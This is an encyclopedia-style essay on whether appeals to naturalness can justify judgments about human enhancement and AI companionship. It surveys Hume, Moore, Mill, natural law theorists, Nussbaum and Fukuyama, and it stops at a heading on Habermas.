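# Appeals to naturalness as a guide for human enhancement and AI

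## What people mean when they call something natural

An appeal to nature is an argument that something is good or right because it is natural, or bad because it is not. People have made such arguments against contraception, heart transplants, genetically modified crops, cloning and, lately, love affairs with chatbots, and in favour of organic food and herbal remedies. In bioethics the appeal matters most in the debate over human enhancement, meaning interventions that raise a human capacity above its normal healthy range or add a new one. Nobody can judge such an argument without knowing what its maker means by "natural". David Hume wrote that no word is "more ambiguous and equivocal" than "nature", in *Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740).

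### Two cases

In a hypothetical case, doctors give a healthy person a one-time gene therapy that raises intelligence by altering some of the genes at work in the brain. From then on, the person reasons faster and remembers more. By stipulation, the therapy has no harmful side effects, so anyone who still objects has to give a reason other than danger.

The second case is already real. Tait (2026), in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners*, describes a 44-year-old woman from Massachusetts, under the false name Vera, who started using AI in 2023 for small jobs such as working out the calories in her dogs' food. Vera is now in a romantic relationship with "Theodore", a customised version of the chatbot Claude. The two exchanged declarations of love in November 2025. Other people form attachments to products that companies sell for the purpose. One is Replika,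 which by its own count has more than 42 million registered users, according to Ellerton (2026), in *Are Chatbots Better Partners?*

Many people would call both cases unnatural, and researchers have tried to measure this reaction in surveys of attitudes to AI relationships. It is less obvious which part of each case people would be calling unnatural. The philosopher Helena Siipi (2008) observes in *Dimensions of Naturalness* that people apply the word to objects, traits, events, actions and whole states of affairs, and that a judgment about one does not carry over to another. Having a transplanted heart may be an unnatural trait, but it does not make the person unnatural. So in the first case people could mean the procedure, the heightened intelligence or the person who has it. In the second they could mean the chatbot, Vera's feelings or the relationship.

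### The senses of the word

In the widest sense, everything that obeys the laws of physics is natural. Hume contrasted nature in this sense with miracles. Robots and particle accelerators are as natural as wild deer by this definition. The example comes from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Ideas about naturalness in public and political debates* (2015), a British study of how the press, Parliament, campaigners and scientists use the word. Both the therapy and Theodore work by ordinary physics, so anyone who calls them unnatural must mean something else.

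A much stricter sense reserves the word for what human action has not touched. In Siipi's formulation, a natural thing "exists and has its properties independently of human beings". Engineers built Theodore and doctors altered the patient's genes, so neither case counts as natural in this sense. Cooked food and poems do not count either, and perhaps nothing on Earth does, because human pollution now reaches every ecosystem. John Stuart Mill presented these two senses as a dilemma, since everything people do is natural in one and unnatural in the other. When people call something unnatural, they usually mean something narrower, such as that it was deliberately designed or involves advanced technology. Someone who pollutes a field by accident, for example, has changed it without turning it into an artefact.

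Human conduct needs separate treatment because all of it comes from human beings. One proposal counts an action as natural when it comes more from biology than from culture. Francis Fukuyama, a political theorist and critic of biotechnology, means what people tend to do in every culture because of their genes. Another proposal counts an action as natural when people do it spontaneously, without much thought. By this standard, the second case looks rather different. Vera did not set out to find an AI companion; "it just kind of happened". Jessica Szczuka, a psychologist whom Ellerton quotes, explains that chatbots give off social signals similar to people's because they follow the model of human conversation, and that the feelings people develop partly resemble those in human relationships. A person's response to an artificial partner may therefore be quite spontaneous. Other philosophers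 hold that reason defines human nature, so they count considered actions as natural rather than spontaneous ones.

"Natural" can also mean *normal for the species*, either statistically or functionally. Something is statistically normal if it is common. A therapy that raised someone from average to somewhat above-average intelligence would keep them within the common range, but one that produced a mind unlike any before it would not. Openness to dating a chatbot may also be common, at least among online daters. A report by the software company Norton, which Tait cites, put it at 67 per cent. Hume saw a problem with the statistical standard, which is that what counts as rare depends on how many examples we have observed, and that number can change. A body part is functionally normal if it does its job. A heart that pumps too little blood is abnormal in this sense, and so, Siipi notes, is one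 that pumps too efficiently. It is harder to say whether a brain could be abnormally good at thinking, because there is no agreed measure of how much thinking a brain is supposed to do.

Some people mean that a thing *evolved*, as human intelligence did and the extra intelligence from the therapy did not. But if the therapy copies a gene variant that some people already carry from birth, its result would match something that evolution produced, even though its history would be artificial. Siipi gives the parallel example of an ecosystem that people have restored to the same properties as the original. It is unnatural to someone who cares about origins but not to someone who cares about present properties. Other people call an action natural if it helps whoever performs it to survive or reproduce. Romance with a chatbot may be unnatural in this sense, since it produces no children.

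"Natural" can also mean serving a *purpose*, the proper end of a living thing or of one of its parts or activities. Aristotle called such an end a *telos*; in religious versions, it is what God intended. The traditional Catholic objection to contraception has this form. Someone might object to Theodore in the same way, arguing that romantic love exists to join two people or to lead to children, and that a chatbot diverts it. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions Because Not Enough Babies Are Being Born*, finds a partly similar worry behind new Chinese rules against "emotional dependence" on chatbots, though a government can want more births without any theory of what love is for.

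On a milder version of the purpose view, satisfying needs in moderation is natural, while neglecting or overindulging them is unnatural. Ellerton cites a testimonial from Replika's own website in which a user says her AI companion taught her to give and accept love again. If so, the relationship met a need and may be natural in this sense. The therapy is harder to classify. Siipi doubts that we know enough about the human telos to tell whether a particular gene transfer would bring anyone closer to it.

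People often use "natural" to mean only *customary*. Britain's prime minister Tony Blair reminded the Royal Society in 2002 that critics had attacked the first heart transplants as unnatural, and that surveys now ranked them among the most beneficial results of modern science. In *Nature, Human Nature, and Biotechnology*, Kaebnick (2008) gives the similar example of pain relief in childbirth, which some people once opposed as unnatural and which doctors could not now decently refuse. Familiarity depends on people as well as on the treatment, so a treatment could be unnatural to one generation and natural to the next without itself changing.

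Finally, "natural" can mean *balanced*, in the sense that a natural way of acting causes only changes the surrounding system can absorb. Siipi's example, taken from the environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston, is that a farmer would be foolish to plant cotton in New England. Critics of enhancement make a similar point about the body and mind. *Limits to human enhancement* (Hofmann 2017) describes their concern that human nature is a complex whole, so improving one ability may undermine the rest. With an AI partner, the balance would have to be social. Replika's advertising promises a companion "always on your side", and a critic could say that such a partner upsets the give and take that human couples depend on.

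A single thing can be unnatural in several of these ways. Siipi gives the example of a cow genetically modified to produce medicine in its milk. The cow has an unusual origin and an unusual property, and it looks unfamiliar to most people. Speakers don't always have a definition in mind, and sometimes use "unnatural" to express disgust. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics found that British writers and politicians mostly used "natural" neutrally but used "unnatural" to suggest that something was wrong. It concluded that the words often stand in for other concerns that people find hard to express.

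### More natural and less natural

Some senses of "natural" are all or nothing, such as not being an artefact or not being against God's will. Most of the others come in degrees. Conservationists, for example, call one forest more natural than another even though people have affected both.

Ranking things in this way requires a measure, and Siipi distinguishes several. One is how much time and effort people spent on a thing and how invasive their methods were, a second is how much they changed it, and a third is how many of its present properties they caused. A thing can rank high on one measure and low on another. A therapy that altered one gene would account for very few of the patient's properties, but many would regard its method as highly invasive. Two plants that were changed equally are equally unnatural on the second measure, even if one took decades of work and the other almost none.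 The claim that the therapy is "more unnatural" than private tutoring is therefore incomplete unless the speaker says in what respect.

### Therapy and enhancement

Much of the enhancement debate depends on an idea of what is normal. Therapy restores normal healthy function, while enhancement goes beyond it. Bioconservatives hold that people should not change human biology beyond therapy, or should do so only with great reluctance. By these definitions, a "gene therapy" that raises normal intelligence is an enhancement, despite its name.

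The same procedure can be a treatment or an enhancement, depending on its use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) gives the example of surgery that strengthens the ankle, which is a treatment for an injured cyclist and an enhancement for a healthy one who wants to win. It is hard to say what makes the difference. If medical professions decide, the boundary moves whenever they do, and they have a long record of taking on new problems as medical ones. If the test is normal function, meaning what people of the same age and sex can typically do, then vaccines would seem to be enhancements because they raise the body's resistance above its ordinary level, yet almost everyone accepts them as medicine. Disability scholars add that the typical range is a poor guide to how people can flourish. Holding a powered wheelchair to that range, for example, would mean making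 it slow down at the distance where a walker would tire.

A third test is whether the patient has a diagnosable disease. By this test, growth hormone is treatment for a child who lacks it and enhancement for a short child with normal levels. But doctors can create new diagnoses, and cosmetic surgeons already justify some of their work by saying it relieves psychological suffering.

Some changes to intelligence are hard to classify as either therapy or enhancement. Suppose the therapy raises a healthy woman's intelligence from well below average to average. She had no disease, so this doesn't look like therapy. It also isn't enhancement under the definition above, because it didn't take her above the normal range. On a stricter view, though, anything beyond the range she was born with would be enhancement.

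Some writers let therapy and enhancement overlap. Hofmann reports one scheme with a separate class of therapeutic enhancements, which leave patients able to do more than they could before they fell ill. Julian Savulescu, a philosopher who defends enhancement, goes further and treats all therapy as a subclass of enhancement. Erik Malmquist defends the distinction between the two. He argues that disease takes away people's capacity to pursue almost any kind of life, that it is easier to specify what avoiding cystic fibrosis involves than what improving intelligence involves, and that preventing disease is a more urgent matter of justice. He grants that this does not produce a sharp line.

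### Good in itself, or a sign of something good

People who agree on what "natural" means can still use it to make different claims. Some may hold that naturalness is good in itself. Kaebnick describes the belief that leaving a natural state of affairs alone has a moral value of its own, which people should weigh against other values. *Seven Ways Not to Think about the Natural* describes a modest version, in which being natural always or usually adds to a thing's value, though the thing may be bad overall because of its other features.

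The other person may care about naturalness only as a sign, usually of safety. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics quotes a 2013 newspaper remark by someone who had no worries about stem cells because they were "a natural product". That treats naturalness as evidence of safety, which is a factual claim and could be wrong. We also no longer need the sign once we know whether something is safe. We are assuming the gene therapy is safe, so a person who took its unnaturalness as a warning of physical danger has no objection left, while a person who values the unaltered human genome for its own sake still has theirs. We have no such guarantee about Vera's relationship. Someone might call it unnatural because they predict it will leave her lonelier, or because they think it a loss even if she stays happy for the rest of her life.

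Fukuyama's view does not fit neatly under either heading. As Kaebnick explains it, Fukuyama values human nature because typical human needs and abilities are the basis of human rights and equality, so changing them enough would undermine both.

People on both sides of a debate can also appeal to naturalness. Opponents of genetic modification call it unnatural, while supporters of testing IVF embryos for inherited disease point out that the embryos they select could have arisen naturally anyway. In 1988 British parliamentarians condemned homosexuality as unnatural, and some of its defenders have replied that it also occurs among wild animals. Hofmann quotes an argument that enhancement expresses human nature, because "to be human is to strive to be better". Some enthusiasts look forward to enhanced "post-persons" as the next step in human evolution, and some who welcome AI describe it in much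 the same way.

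## From "natural" to "good": the missing premise

Suppose someone objects to the gene therapy for intelligence, which by stipulation has no harmful side effects, on the ground that it is unnatural. The objector presumably thinks that doctors should not offer it. Stated in full, the argument runs:

- Factual premise: the therapy is unnatural.
- Moral premise: whatever is unnatural is wrong.
- Conclusion: the therapy is wrong.

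People tend to leave out the moral premise, but the conclusion does not follow without it. With it, the argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if both premises are. Jing and Li (2025), in *Analysis of the "appeal to nature" argument*, put the case against genetic enhancement into this form and find no fault with its logic. However, "unnatural" has to mean the same thing in both premises. The therapy is unnatural in the sense that people designed it, while the moral premise sounds most convincing when "unnatural" means something closer to "monstrous". An objector who switches between these senses has not given a valid argument.

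### Hume's gap and Moore's fallacy

Two famous ideas in philosophy help to identify the weak point in appeals to nature. Neither is enough to rule out such appeals, though both seem to be.

Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, complained that writers on morality spend pages stating what *is* the case and then, without warning, switch to what *ought* to be. He asked them to explain the change, since he could not see how an *ought* could follow from an *is*. Philosophers now call this the is–ought gap, meaning that a conclusion about what ought to be does not follow from premises that only say what is.

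The is–ought gap isn't limited to appeals to nature. "Theodore makes Vera happy, so she should stay with him" and "This mushroom is deadly, so you shouldn't eat it" both have it. People accept the mushroom argument because they grant the missing premise that you shouldn't poison yourself. Hume's point requires people to state their moral premise, but it does not show that the premise is false. An appeal to nature that states its moral premise has no is–ought gap.

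Hume did object to the appeal itself. In his *Treatise*, he argues that "nature" is ambiguous and that none of three senses of "natural" separates good conduct from bad. If "natural" means "not miraculous", virtue and vice are equally natural. If it means "usual", heroic virtue is "as little natural as the most brutal barbarity". If it means "not artificial", neither virtue nor vice is natural, because people act with designs and intentions.

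The other idea comes from the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore thought that goodness was a simple quality, like yellow. Physicists can identify the vibrations of light that go with yellow, but those vibrations are not what we mean by the word. Similarly, all good things might share some other property, such as being pleasant, but Moore thought it would be a mistake to conclude that goodness *is* that property. He called this mistake the naturalistic fallacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, his main argument was that "It is pleasant, but is it good?" remains an open question, which it would not be if "pleasant" and "good" meant the same thing.

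Despite its name, the naturalistic fallacy has no special connection with naturalness. Moore found it in Jeremy Bentham, who was interested in pleasure, and in T. H. Green, whose ethics rested on metaphysics. Someone who thinks that "good" simply means "natural" commits it, but someone who holds, as a moral conviction, that unnatural acts are wrong does not, because that person makes no claim about what "wrong" means. Many writers nevertheless use the term for any inference from "natural" to "good", as Mason does in *The Unnaturalness Objection to De-Extinction*, a paper about recreating extinct species. This looser use can suggest that Moore proved more than he did. Philosophers also still disagree about the open-question argument. A question can seem open merely because we are ignorant. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it always had been.

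Moore's direct discussion of the advice to "live naturally", in the chapter *Naturalistic Ethics*, holds up whatever we think of that argument. If "natural" means "normal", then health is natural, and most people agree that health is good. But the excellence of Socrates and Shakespeare was not normal. Moore mentions books that had argued that genius was a disease, to suggest that nobody should encourage it. He replied that they had shown only that two common judgments, that health is good and that genius is good, can conflict, and that neither has a better claim to be true. Anyone told that the therapy would produce an abnormal mind can give the same reply.

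Moore also considered people who call something natural when it is necessary for life, and who advise us to live simply, like animals. He saw no reason to think that what is necessary for staying alive is better than what is necessary for studying metaphysics.

### Mill's dilemma

The moral premise is a real moral claim, so we can ask whether it is true. John Stuart Mill attacked it in his posthumous essay *On Nature* (1874), first taking "nature" in its widest sense and then in its strictest.

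If everything that happens is natural, the advice to follow nature is empty, because nobody can do anything else. A man who swallows poison obeys the laws of nature as much as a man who eats his dinner. Mill suspected that people who give this advice are vaguely thinking of something more sensible, that we should *study* nature. A person crossing a narrow bridge without a parapet, for example, does well to pay attention to the laws of equilibrium. But this is only prudence, which helps people carry out whatever plans they have, whether they are poisoners or doctors.

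If "natural" means only what happens without deliberate human action, following nature rules out everything people do on purpose, because the point of acting is to change what would otherwise have happened. It would rule out digging, ploughing, building and wearing clothes.

A defender might retreat to a milder premise, that unnaturalness gives us *some* reason against an action, which other reasons can outweigh. Thomas Douglas discusses this version in *Moral Enhancement* (2008), a paper about using biomedical means to improve people's motives. If "unnatural" means "involving intentional human action", then we would have some reason against using any means to any end, even against improving ourselves by study and reflection. A defender could accept this and add that the reason is normally tiny. But it would then count against private tutoring in the same way as against gene therapy, and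 the objector wanted to distinguish the two.

Mill admitted that "natural" has other meanings, so a defender of appeals to naturalness can rely on one of those. Mason defends a meaning that comes in degrees. In this sense, farmers who learn when their animals are willing to mate, and plan around it, breed them more naturally than farmers who use artificial insemination. We can't say exactly where natural breeding ends, but we can't say exactly when a man becomes bald either, and some men are plainly bald. Douglas also considers a narrower account, on which only technology makes something unnatural.

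Mill's dilemma does not rule out a sense of "unnatural" like "involving a lot of technology", but it isn't clear why being unnatural in this sense would make a thing worse. The philosopher Tim Lewens, whom Hofmann quotes, argues that talk of nature is either an "irrelevant preamble" to the question of which features of human reproduction we should preserve, or an allusion to a mythical "human nature" that already has moral judgments built into it.

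### Nature as an example

Mill's other argument is that almost everything we hang or imprison people for is among "nature's every-day performances". Natural causes kill every living thing, often after prolonged pain. They burn people, starve them, freeze them and crush them with stones. One hurricane can destroy a season's crops, and a small chemical change in an edible root "starves a million of people". If we ought to do as nature does, we ought to do these things too.

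Mill gave two answers to people who say that natural disasters serve good ends we cannot see. First, even if that were true, nobody thinks we would serve those ends by causing disasters ourselves, so nature would still be no guide to conduct. Second, hardly anyone really believes it, because a believer would have to regard draining a disease-ridden marsh, curing a toothache or putting up an umbrella as an offence against Providence.

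Another reply is that we should follow only the better parts of nature, but then, as Mill saw, people will choose the parts that suit opinions they already hold. *Some remarks on the argument appealing to nature against synthetic biology* (2024) makes this point against the bioethicist Leon Kass, who hoped to find moral guidance in the living world. A female black widow that eats her mate is behaving as naturally as the gentler creatures Kass had in mind.

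These examples show that natural things can be bad, but refuting the moral premise requires showing that unnatural things can be good. Someone could consistently think that both earthquakes and cloning are terrible. Good unnatural things are easy to find, though. Mill's examples were courage, which people achieve only by overcoming a natural fear, and cleanliness, to which he thought most of humanity was indifferent. The philosopher John Harris, whom Jing and Li cite, gives the example of medicine. People naturally fall ill and die early, so doctors who refused to interfere with nature could do very little for them. A bioconservative may answer that Harris is describing therapy, not enhancement. That answer treats the normal as good, so it is open to Moore's objection that Shakespeare's excellence was not normal.

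Mill extended his argument to animals, which he described as divided into "devourers and devoured". Philosophers have since written about the suffering of wild animals, which is caused by predators but also by disease, parasites, hunger and bad weather. In many species most of the young die early. The writer Brian Tomasik argued in 2009 that this suffering deserves far more attention, partly because wild animals vastly outnumber the animals that people keep. A year later the philosopher Jeff McMahan argued that there are reasons to want carnivorous species to disappear, though he warned against trying to bring this about with our present knowledge. More recently Kyle Johannsen has argued that we have a collective obligation to help wild animals and to research safe ways of doing so.

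We can't tell from death rates alone whether wild animals suffer more than they flourish, and writers in this field disagree about it. But the objection to the appeal to nature requires only that starving is bad for a fawn and that we would have some reason to prevent it if we could do so without making anything else worse.

Many people feel strongly that we should leave predators alone, and some critics of animal rights think that a duty to stop lions from hunting would be absurd. Often their reason is that we would probably wreck the ecosystem. That reason would no longer apply if we learned to intervene safely. Anyone who would still refuse to intervene presumably thinks that wildness is valuable in itself. This view is coherent, but it requires weighing the value of wildness against the animals' pain.

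Supporters of new technologies also make the mistake of assuming that if something happens in nature, it is right for people to do it. The philosopher Ronald Sandler defends moving genes between species partly on the ground that species sometimes interbreed without human help, and nobody thinks that unethical. Mason answers that a person who organises a dog fight has done something wrong, even though nobody has when wild dogs fight.

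### Three narrower premises

An objector can replace the sweeping premise that everything unnatural is wrong with a more specific one. Jing and Li find three such premises in the debate over genetic enhancement: that it is wrong to play God, to tamper with evolution, or to change human nature. Each argument also needs the factual premise that genetic enhancement does what the moral premise forbids. Jing and Li attack both premises of all three arguments, with mixed success.

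The charge of playing God can persuade only people who believe in God. Jing and Li add that believers have no clear way to apply it. Genesis gives humans authority over other creatures but does not specify which uses of that authority go too far. The philosopher Gary Comstock has argued that if God made people in his own image, their wish to understand and alter the chemistry of life may express that image, as writing poetry does.

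They answer the idea that evolution should run its course by citing Frances Kamm's reminder that cancer cells and poisons are part of nature too. They also argue that nobody can tell whether a technology has altered the course of evolution, because nobody can predict what that course would have been. This is unconvincing, because a person who dams a river has changed where it flows even if nobody could have mapped its future path. Their better argument is a version of Mill's dilemma. If "evolution" excludes human influence, the people who first tamed wolves were tampering with it, and if it includes human influence, genetic enhancement is part of it.

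Jing and Li point out that people already differ in their genes and abilities without anyone being less human for it, and they expect the same to be true of people with enhanced genes. That seems right for a therapy that makes someone as clever as the cleverest people alive, but it leaves open whether a much larger change would matter. They also cite Robert Nozick, who argued that a trait does not become valuable merely because only humans have it. But natural law thinkers don't rely on uniqueness alone. They derive what is good for us from the purposes proper to human nature.

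### Limits that give an activity its value

The philosopher Tuija Takala rejected the charge of unnaturalness in a 2004 paper, but conceded that even people with philosophical training catch themselves thinking "That is unnatural!" and becoming suspicious. In *Making Sense of the Immorality of Unnaturalness* (2009), Mark Sheehan tried to show that this reaction has some merit. As Mason explains Sheehan's view, "unnatural" is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. "Cruel" is a standard example. Calling an act cruel describes the kind of act it is and also condemns it, even if it turns out well. If "unnatural" works in the same way, the moral premise is not missing, because it is part of what the word means.

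The most persuasive example comes from sport. Some runners refuse performance-enhancing drugs because the drugs are "unnatural". The drugs would make them faster, but they want a fast time to be an achievement, and it is one only because of limits that the drugs would remove. Mason imagines rich athletes who edit their genes for speed. They would beat everyone else but could claim less credit, and being one of the world's fastest runners would no longer mean what it does now. This argument doesn't depend on side effects, so it could apply to a perfectly safe therapy.

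The argument applies only where the limits matter, though. A chess player who has the intelligence therapy before a tournament may well spoil the achievement of winning, but if a scientist has it and then develops a better malaria vaccine, the vaccine protects just as many children. A critic could make the same argument about Vera's relationship. A human partner's patience may mean something partly because he could have lost it, and if Theodore cannot lose his, Vera is missing what makes a partner's patience worth having. That argument depends on what love requires and what Theodore is like, not on whether chatbots are natural.

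Another problem with relying on thick concepts in general is that a community can build a bad judgment into a word. Laws against interracial marriage remained in force in parts of the United States until 1967, and their supporters commonly called such marriages unnatural. They were describing and condemning at once, as Sheehan says people do, and they were wrong. Mason replies that the racial categories corresponded to nothing real, so the description was false as well. But someone could describe a thing accurately and still have no good reason to condemn it. Whoever calls something unnatural still has to explain what is bad about it, as the runners can.

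### A way of urging caution

Members of the public who call an enhancement unnatural may not mean it literally. They have seldom worked out a theory of nature, and may instead be expressing a general conservative concern about the technology. If so, the right response is to find out which practical worries lie behind it. Anne Chapman, whom Mason quotes, thinks that people who call a technology unnatural are expressing "radical uncertainty" about what it will do. Jing and Li reject the argument from naturalness but accept that it can serve as a warning about risk.

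On this reading, the added premise is the factual claim that unfamiliar interventions in complicated systems often do unforeseen harm, which evidence can support. In the nineteenth century, acclimatisation societies brought foreign species to New Zealand to enrich its wildlife. In 1897 a speaker at the Otago Institute regretted that the societies' zeal had been "greater than their knowledge", because some of the new species had done permanent damage. Mason concludes that the unnaturalness of recreating extinct animals is a reason for caution rather than prohibition. Evolution may give further reasons to expect this kind of harm when we alter the human body.

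This interpretation is generous, but it can misrepresent people who would oppose the therapy even if it were guaranteed to be safe, because their objection is not a call for caution.

Other versions depend on claims about well-being or justice. *Natural Selection, Childrearing, and the Ethics of Marriage (and Divorce)* (2012) defends a principle of "default natural ethics", which recommends norms that fit our evolved nature, other things being equal, because norms that don't fit it tend to make people miserable through needless prohibition and repression. The principle is not much use to bioconservatives, since the paper argues for the biomedical enhancement of relationships.

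Mason finds a concern about justice in C. S. Lewis, who wrote that man's power over nature is really a power that some men exercise over others. For example, researchers outside New Zealand have worked on recreating the moa, a large extinct bird, without involving the Māori, who have the closest cultural ties to it.

Each version that survives therefore needs a premise of its own, and they bear very differently on a safe therapy for intelligence.

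| Version of the appeal | Premise it needs | Force against a safe therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Lost limits | The intervention removes a limit that gives the activity its value | Some in contests, little where results matter |
| Caution | Interventions like this often do unforeseen harm | None by stipulation, but real therapies come without a guarantee |
| Well-being | Going against evolved dispositions makes people unhappy | Only if the therapy frustrates those dispositions |
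| Justice | Those who control the technology will gain unfair power over others | Depends on who can get it |
| Value in itself | What people have not altered is valuable for that reason | Some, if the premise is true |

Naturalness itself matters morally only in the last of these. Mill's examples do not refute it, because a thing can be valuable in one respect and dreadful overall. But its defenders have to explain how much value the unaltered state has, and why altering a gene should destroy more of that value than ploughing a field.

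## Natural purposes and human nature

Hume complained that writers slip from *is* to *ought*, but many earlier philosophers would not have seen this as a mistake. Aristotle held that each natural thing tends towards a goal, which is its good, so a full description of an acorn includes what it is for an acorn to do well. Cottingham (2022), in *Which naturalism?*, finds similarly rich ideas of nature in the Stoics, in Aquinas and even in Descartes, who thought that the "natural light" of reason shows us what is good. Appeals to nature usually lack a moral premise, but on such a view the description of nature includes it. Several modern arguments about enhancement try to recover something like this view for human nature.

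### The natural law argument

Natural law thinkers argue that human beings have a nature with proper ends, and that an intervention is wrong if it damages those ends. Which interventions this rules out depends largely on what the ends are. In *Technological Innovation and Natural Law*, Woodward follows the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas in sorting them into four groups: life, health and safety; having and raising children; knowledge, especially of God; and life in society.

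Anderson and Tollefsen (2008) give the most detailed application to enhancement in *Biotech Enhancement and Natural Law*. They begin by claiming that a person is a rational animal, a living human body that can reason and choose, rather than a mind that happens to have a body. They conclude that each of us has existed since conception, because that is when the organism began.

Anderson and Tollefsen then look for "basic goods", which people can sensibly want for their own sake. Nobody wants medicine for its own sake, but people can want health that way, along with knowledge, beauty, skilled work, play, friendship, marriage, and harmony between their feelings and their judgments. These things are good for anyone with a human nature. It is therefore unreasonable to attack another person's life while knowing that life is good for everyone with that nature. They conclude that we should always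 respect all the basic goods in all people.

Hume's objection does not apply to this argument, because Anderson and Tollefsen start from a judgment about value rather than from biology. They think that anyone who reflects will see that knowledge is worth having, and they use "human nature" mainly to specify whose good they mean. A critic has to argue that their list of goods is wrong or that they apply it badly.

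### What natural law thinkers would allow

Anderson and Tollefsen examine the means of an enhancement first, then its ends, then its effects on the wider culture. At the first step, they reject research that destroys embryos and screening that leads to some being discarded, because they regard embryos as persons. They also object to cloning and in vitro fertilisation because producing a child in a laboratory treats it as an artefact, even if its parents later love it as much as any other parents would. But these objections apply just as much to parents who screen embryos for a fatal disease, so they are not really objections to enhancement. They also will not persuade anyone who doubts that an embryo is a person.

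The two accept a surprisingly wide range of ends. They would allow larger lungs, which could help swimmers and singers, as well as perfect pitch, five or ten more healthy years in middle age, and a microchip in the brain for making telephone calls. If it is acceptable to hold the machinery in one's hand, they see no objection in principle to putting it in one's head. But they would object to replacing soldiers' senses with computer navigation systems, because the soldiers might lose the enjoyment of music and painting.

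They would also forbid any technique for "downloading" courage or friendship. They explain why with Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people floating in a tank the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend. Most philosophers agree with Nozick that plugging in for life would be a terrible choice, apparently because we want to do these things as well as feel that we are doing them. Friendship requires commitments, and nobody can make a commitment on someone else's behalf. By contrast, a person who downloaded expertise would really be better off, though they would have missed the chance to become, by their own effort, someone who cares about the subject.

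Anderson and Tollefsen do not discuss a one-time gene therapy for intelligence, but they offer a rule of thumb that medicine is on safer ground when it improves people's capacities than when it gives them the results directly. Intelligence is a capacity, and the patient would still have to do the thinking, so the therapy seems to pass as long as it does not damage the ability to reason and choose, where they urge special care. Vera's relationship with her chatbot, Theodore, probably fails, because if he cannot commit himself to anything, she lacks the good of friendship however strongly she feels that she has it.

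Woodward is more cautious. He thinks a society that is already doing well should refuse a new technology until its makers show that it will not make life worse in other ways, and by this standard he doubts that even smartphones were a good idea. He considers a society natural if it secures the basic human goods, with or without technology, so he does not object to smartphones for being artificial.

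Woodward also sees a difficulty for his own theory. A radical enhancement might change human nature, and then human goods would be the wrong standard, just as the standard for a good fish is wrong for a frog. He therefore proposes a "personal natural law", made up of goods for any person, human or not, such as friendship and union with God. It would forbid removing people's capacity for loneliness but would probably allow writing immunity to diseases into the genome. It doesn't settle whether we should become more than human if that would let us enjoy friendship and knowledge more fully. Woodward answers that question from Christian theology, on the grounds that God took on human nature and that human weakness helps people to accept God's grace. To readers who don't share those beliefs, he offers only the advice to be careful.

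### Nature as an account of flourishing

Virtue ethics appeals to human nature less directly. It concerns what sort of person to be and what sort of life to lead. Aristotle thought we should lead a life of *eudaimonia*, or flourishing, and that humans flourish by reasoning well because reason distinguishes us from other animals. Like Nozick, Bernard Williams doubted that uniqueness confers value, since people could use the same principle to recommend making fires or killing things for fun. Many modern virtue ethicists reply that people who already have moral views can improve them by asking what kind of beings they are, which is different from deriving morality from biology.

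The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed the "capabilities approach" with the economist Amartya Sen, gives a version of this idea that can guide policy. She holds that a society is just to the extent that it enables people to exercise basic human capabilities, such as health, thought, play and attachment to others. She identifies these capabilities by asking what people in different cultures and periods have recognised as essential to a human life.

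Nussbaum is not a bioconservative, but Goldin (2026), in *Human Nature and the Transhuman*, uses her capabilities approach to defend limits on enhancement. He argues that we should reject a change if it would destroy one of the capabilities. Merging people into a collective mind would do this, because they could no longer choose what to experience or create. So would a drug that made people immune to all unpleasant emotions, but not one that restored emotional balance. Goldin suggests that genetically engineered super-athletes might threaten the capability for play by ending sport as we know it. He does not object to artificial limbs, or to brain implants that treat aphasia (loss of language).

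These limits permit many enhancements. The therapy for intelligence destroys none of the capabilities and presumably strengthens at least one. In harder cases the approach can fail to give an answer. Nussbaum and Goldin both use it but disagree about prolonging life, one of the most important enhancements there could be. Nussbaum thinks it is a very good thing, while Goldin leans toward Leon Kass's view that an immortal life would not be a human one, and wonders whether growing old gracefully might itself be a basic capability.

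Goldin raises another problem and admits he has no answer to it. The list reflects what people have agreed on so far. If small brain implants accumulated until people lived as parts of a collective, they might no longer agree that making one's own choices is essential to being human. The method would then give no grounds for objecting to living this way.

### Fukuyama on equal rights

Fukuyama (2002) raises a political concern in *Our Posthuman Future*, a talk about his book of that name. He starts from Thomas Jefferson's remark that nature has not made some people with saddles on their backs and others "booted and spurred" to ride them, which he takes as a factual claim on which equal rights depend. In 1776 women and African Americans had no political rights because people believed they lacked the necessary intelligence or emotional character. Rights spread as people learned that this was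 false.

Fukuyama worries that genetic enhancement could turn social advantages into biological ones, because rich parents would be the first to buy improvements for their children. He imagines groups becoming almost separate species, with musicians breeding for music and athletes for athletics. He would therefore allow genetic therapy, even when the changes are inherited, but not attempts to redesign the human species.

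Fukuyama uses "Factor X" to mean whatever human beings share that gives them their dignity, which he says consists of reason, moral choice, language and a broad range of emotions. A reviewer in The Christian Century agrees that rights need some basis in human nature, but finds this one thin and asks why it leaves out faith, hope and love. Tobey, in *What's Really Wrong with Genetic Enhancement*, criticises Factor X as circular and incomplete. The argument easily becomes circular if we say that these abilities matter because they make us human and that being human matters because we have them.

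At the talk, an audience member asked what enhancement would change, since people are already born with very different talents and we deal with this by giving them equality before the law. Fukuyama replied that present differences do not divide people into identifiable groups, and that the rich cannot reliably pass on talent because the children of exceptional people tend to be closer to the average.

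A hereditary class of people who really were cleverer than everyone else would strain any democracy. That is a good reason to worry about politics, but a much weaker reason to think that equal rights would lose their justification. The men who denied rights to others in 1776 made a factual mistake about intelligence and a moral mistake in supposing that cleverer people are entitled to rule the rest. Nobody now thinks that the cleverest person in a town may own the others. Bostrom argues in *Transhumanism* that Fukuyama's only specific argument, apart from "vague feelings of disquiet", is that enhancement is incompatible with equal rights.

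The argument also depends on who receives the enhancement. If doctors gave the intelligence therapy first to the least intelligent people, human beings would become more alike. Fukuyama mentions that governments might step in to "raise the bottom" in this way. His objection is to unequal access, and it would apply equally if the rich had gained their advantage naturally.

### Habermas on authorship

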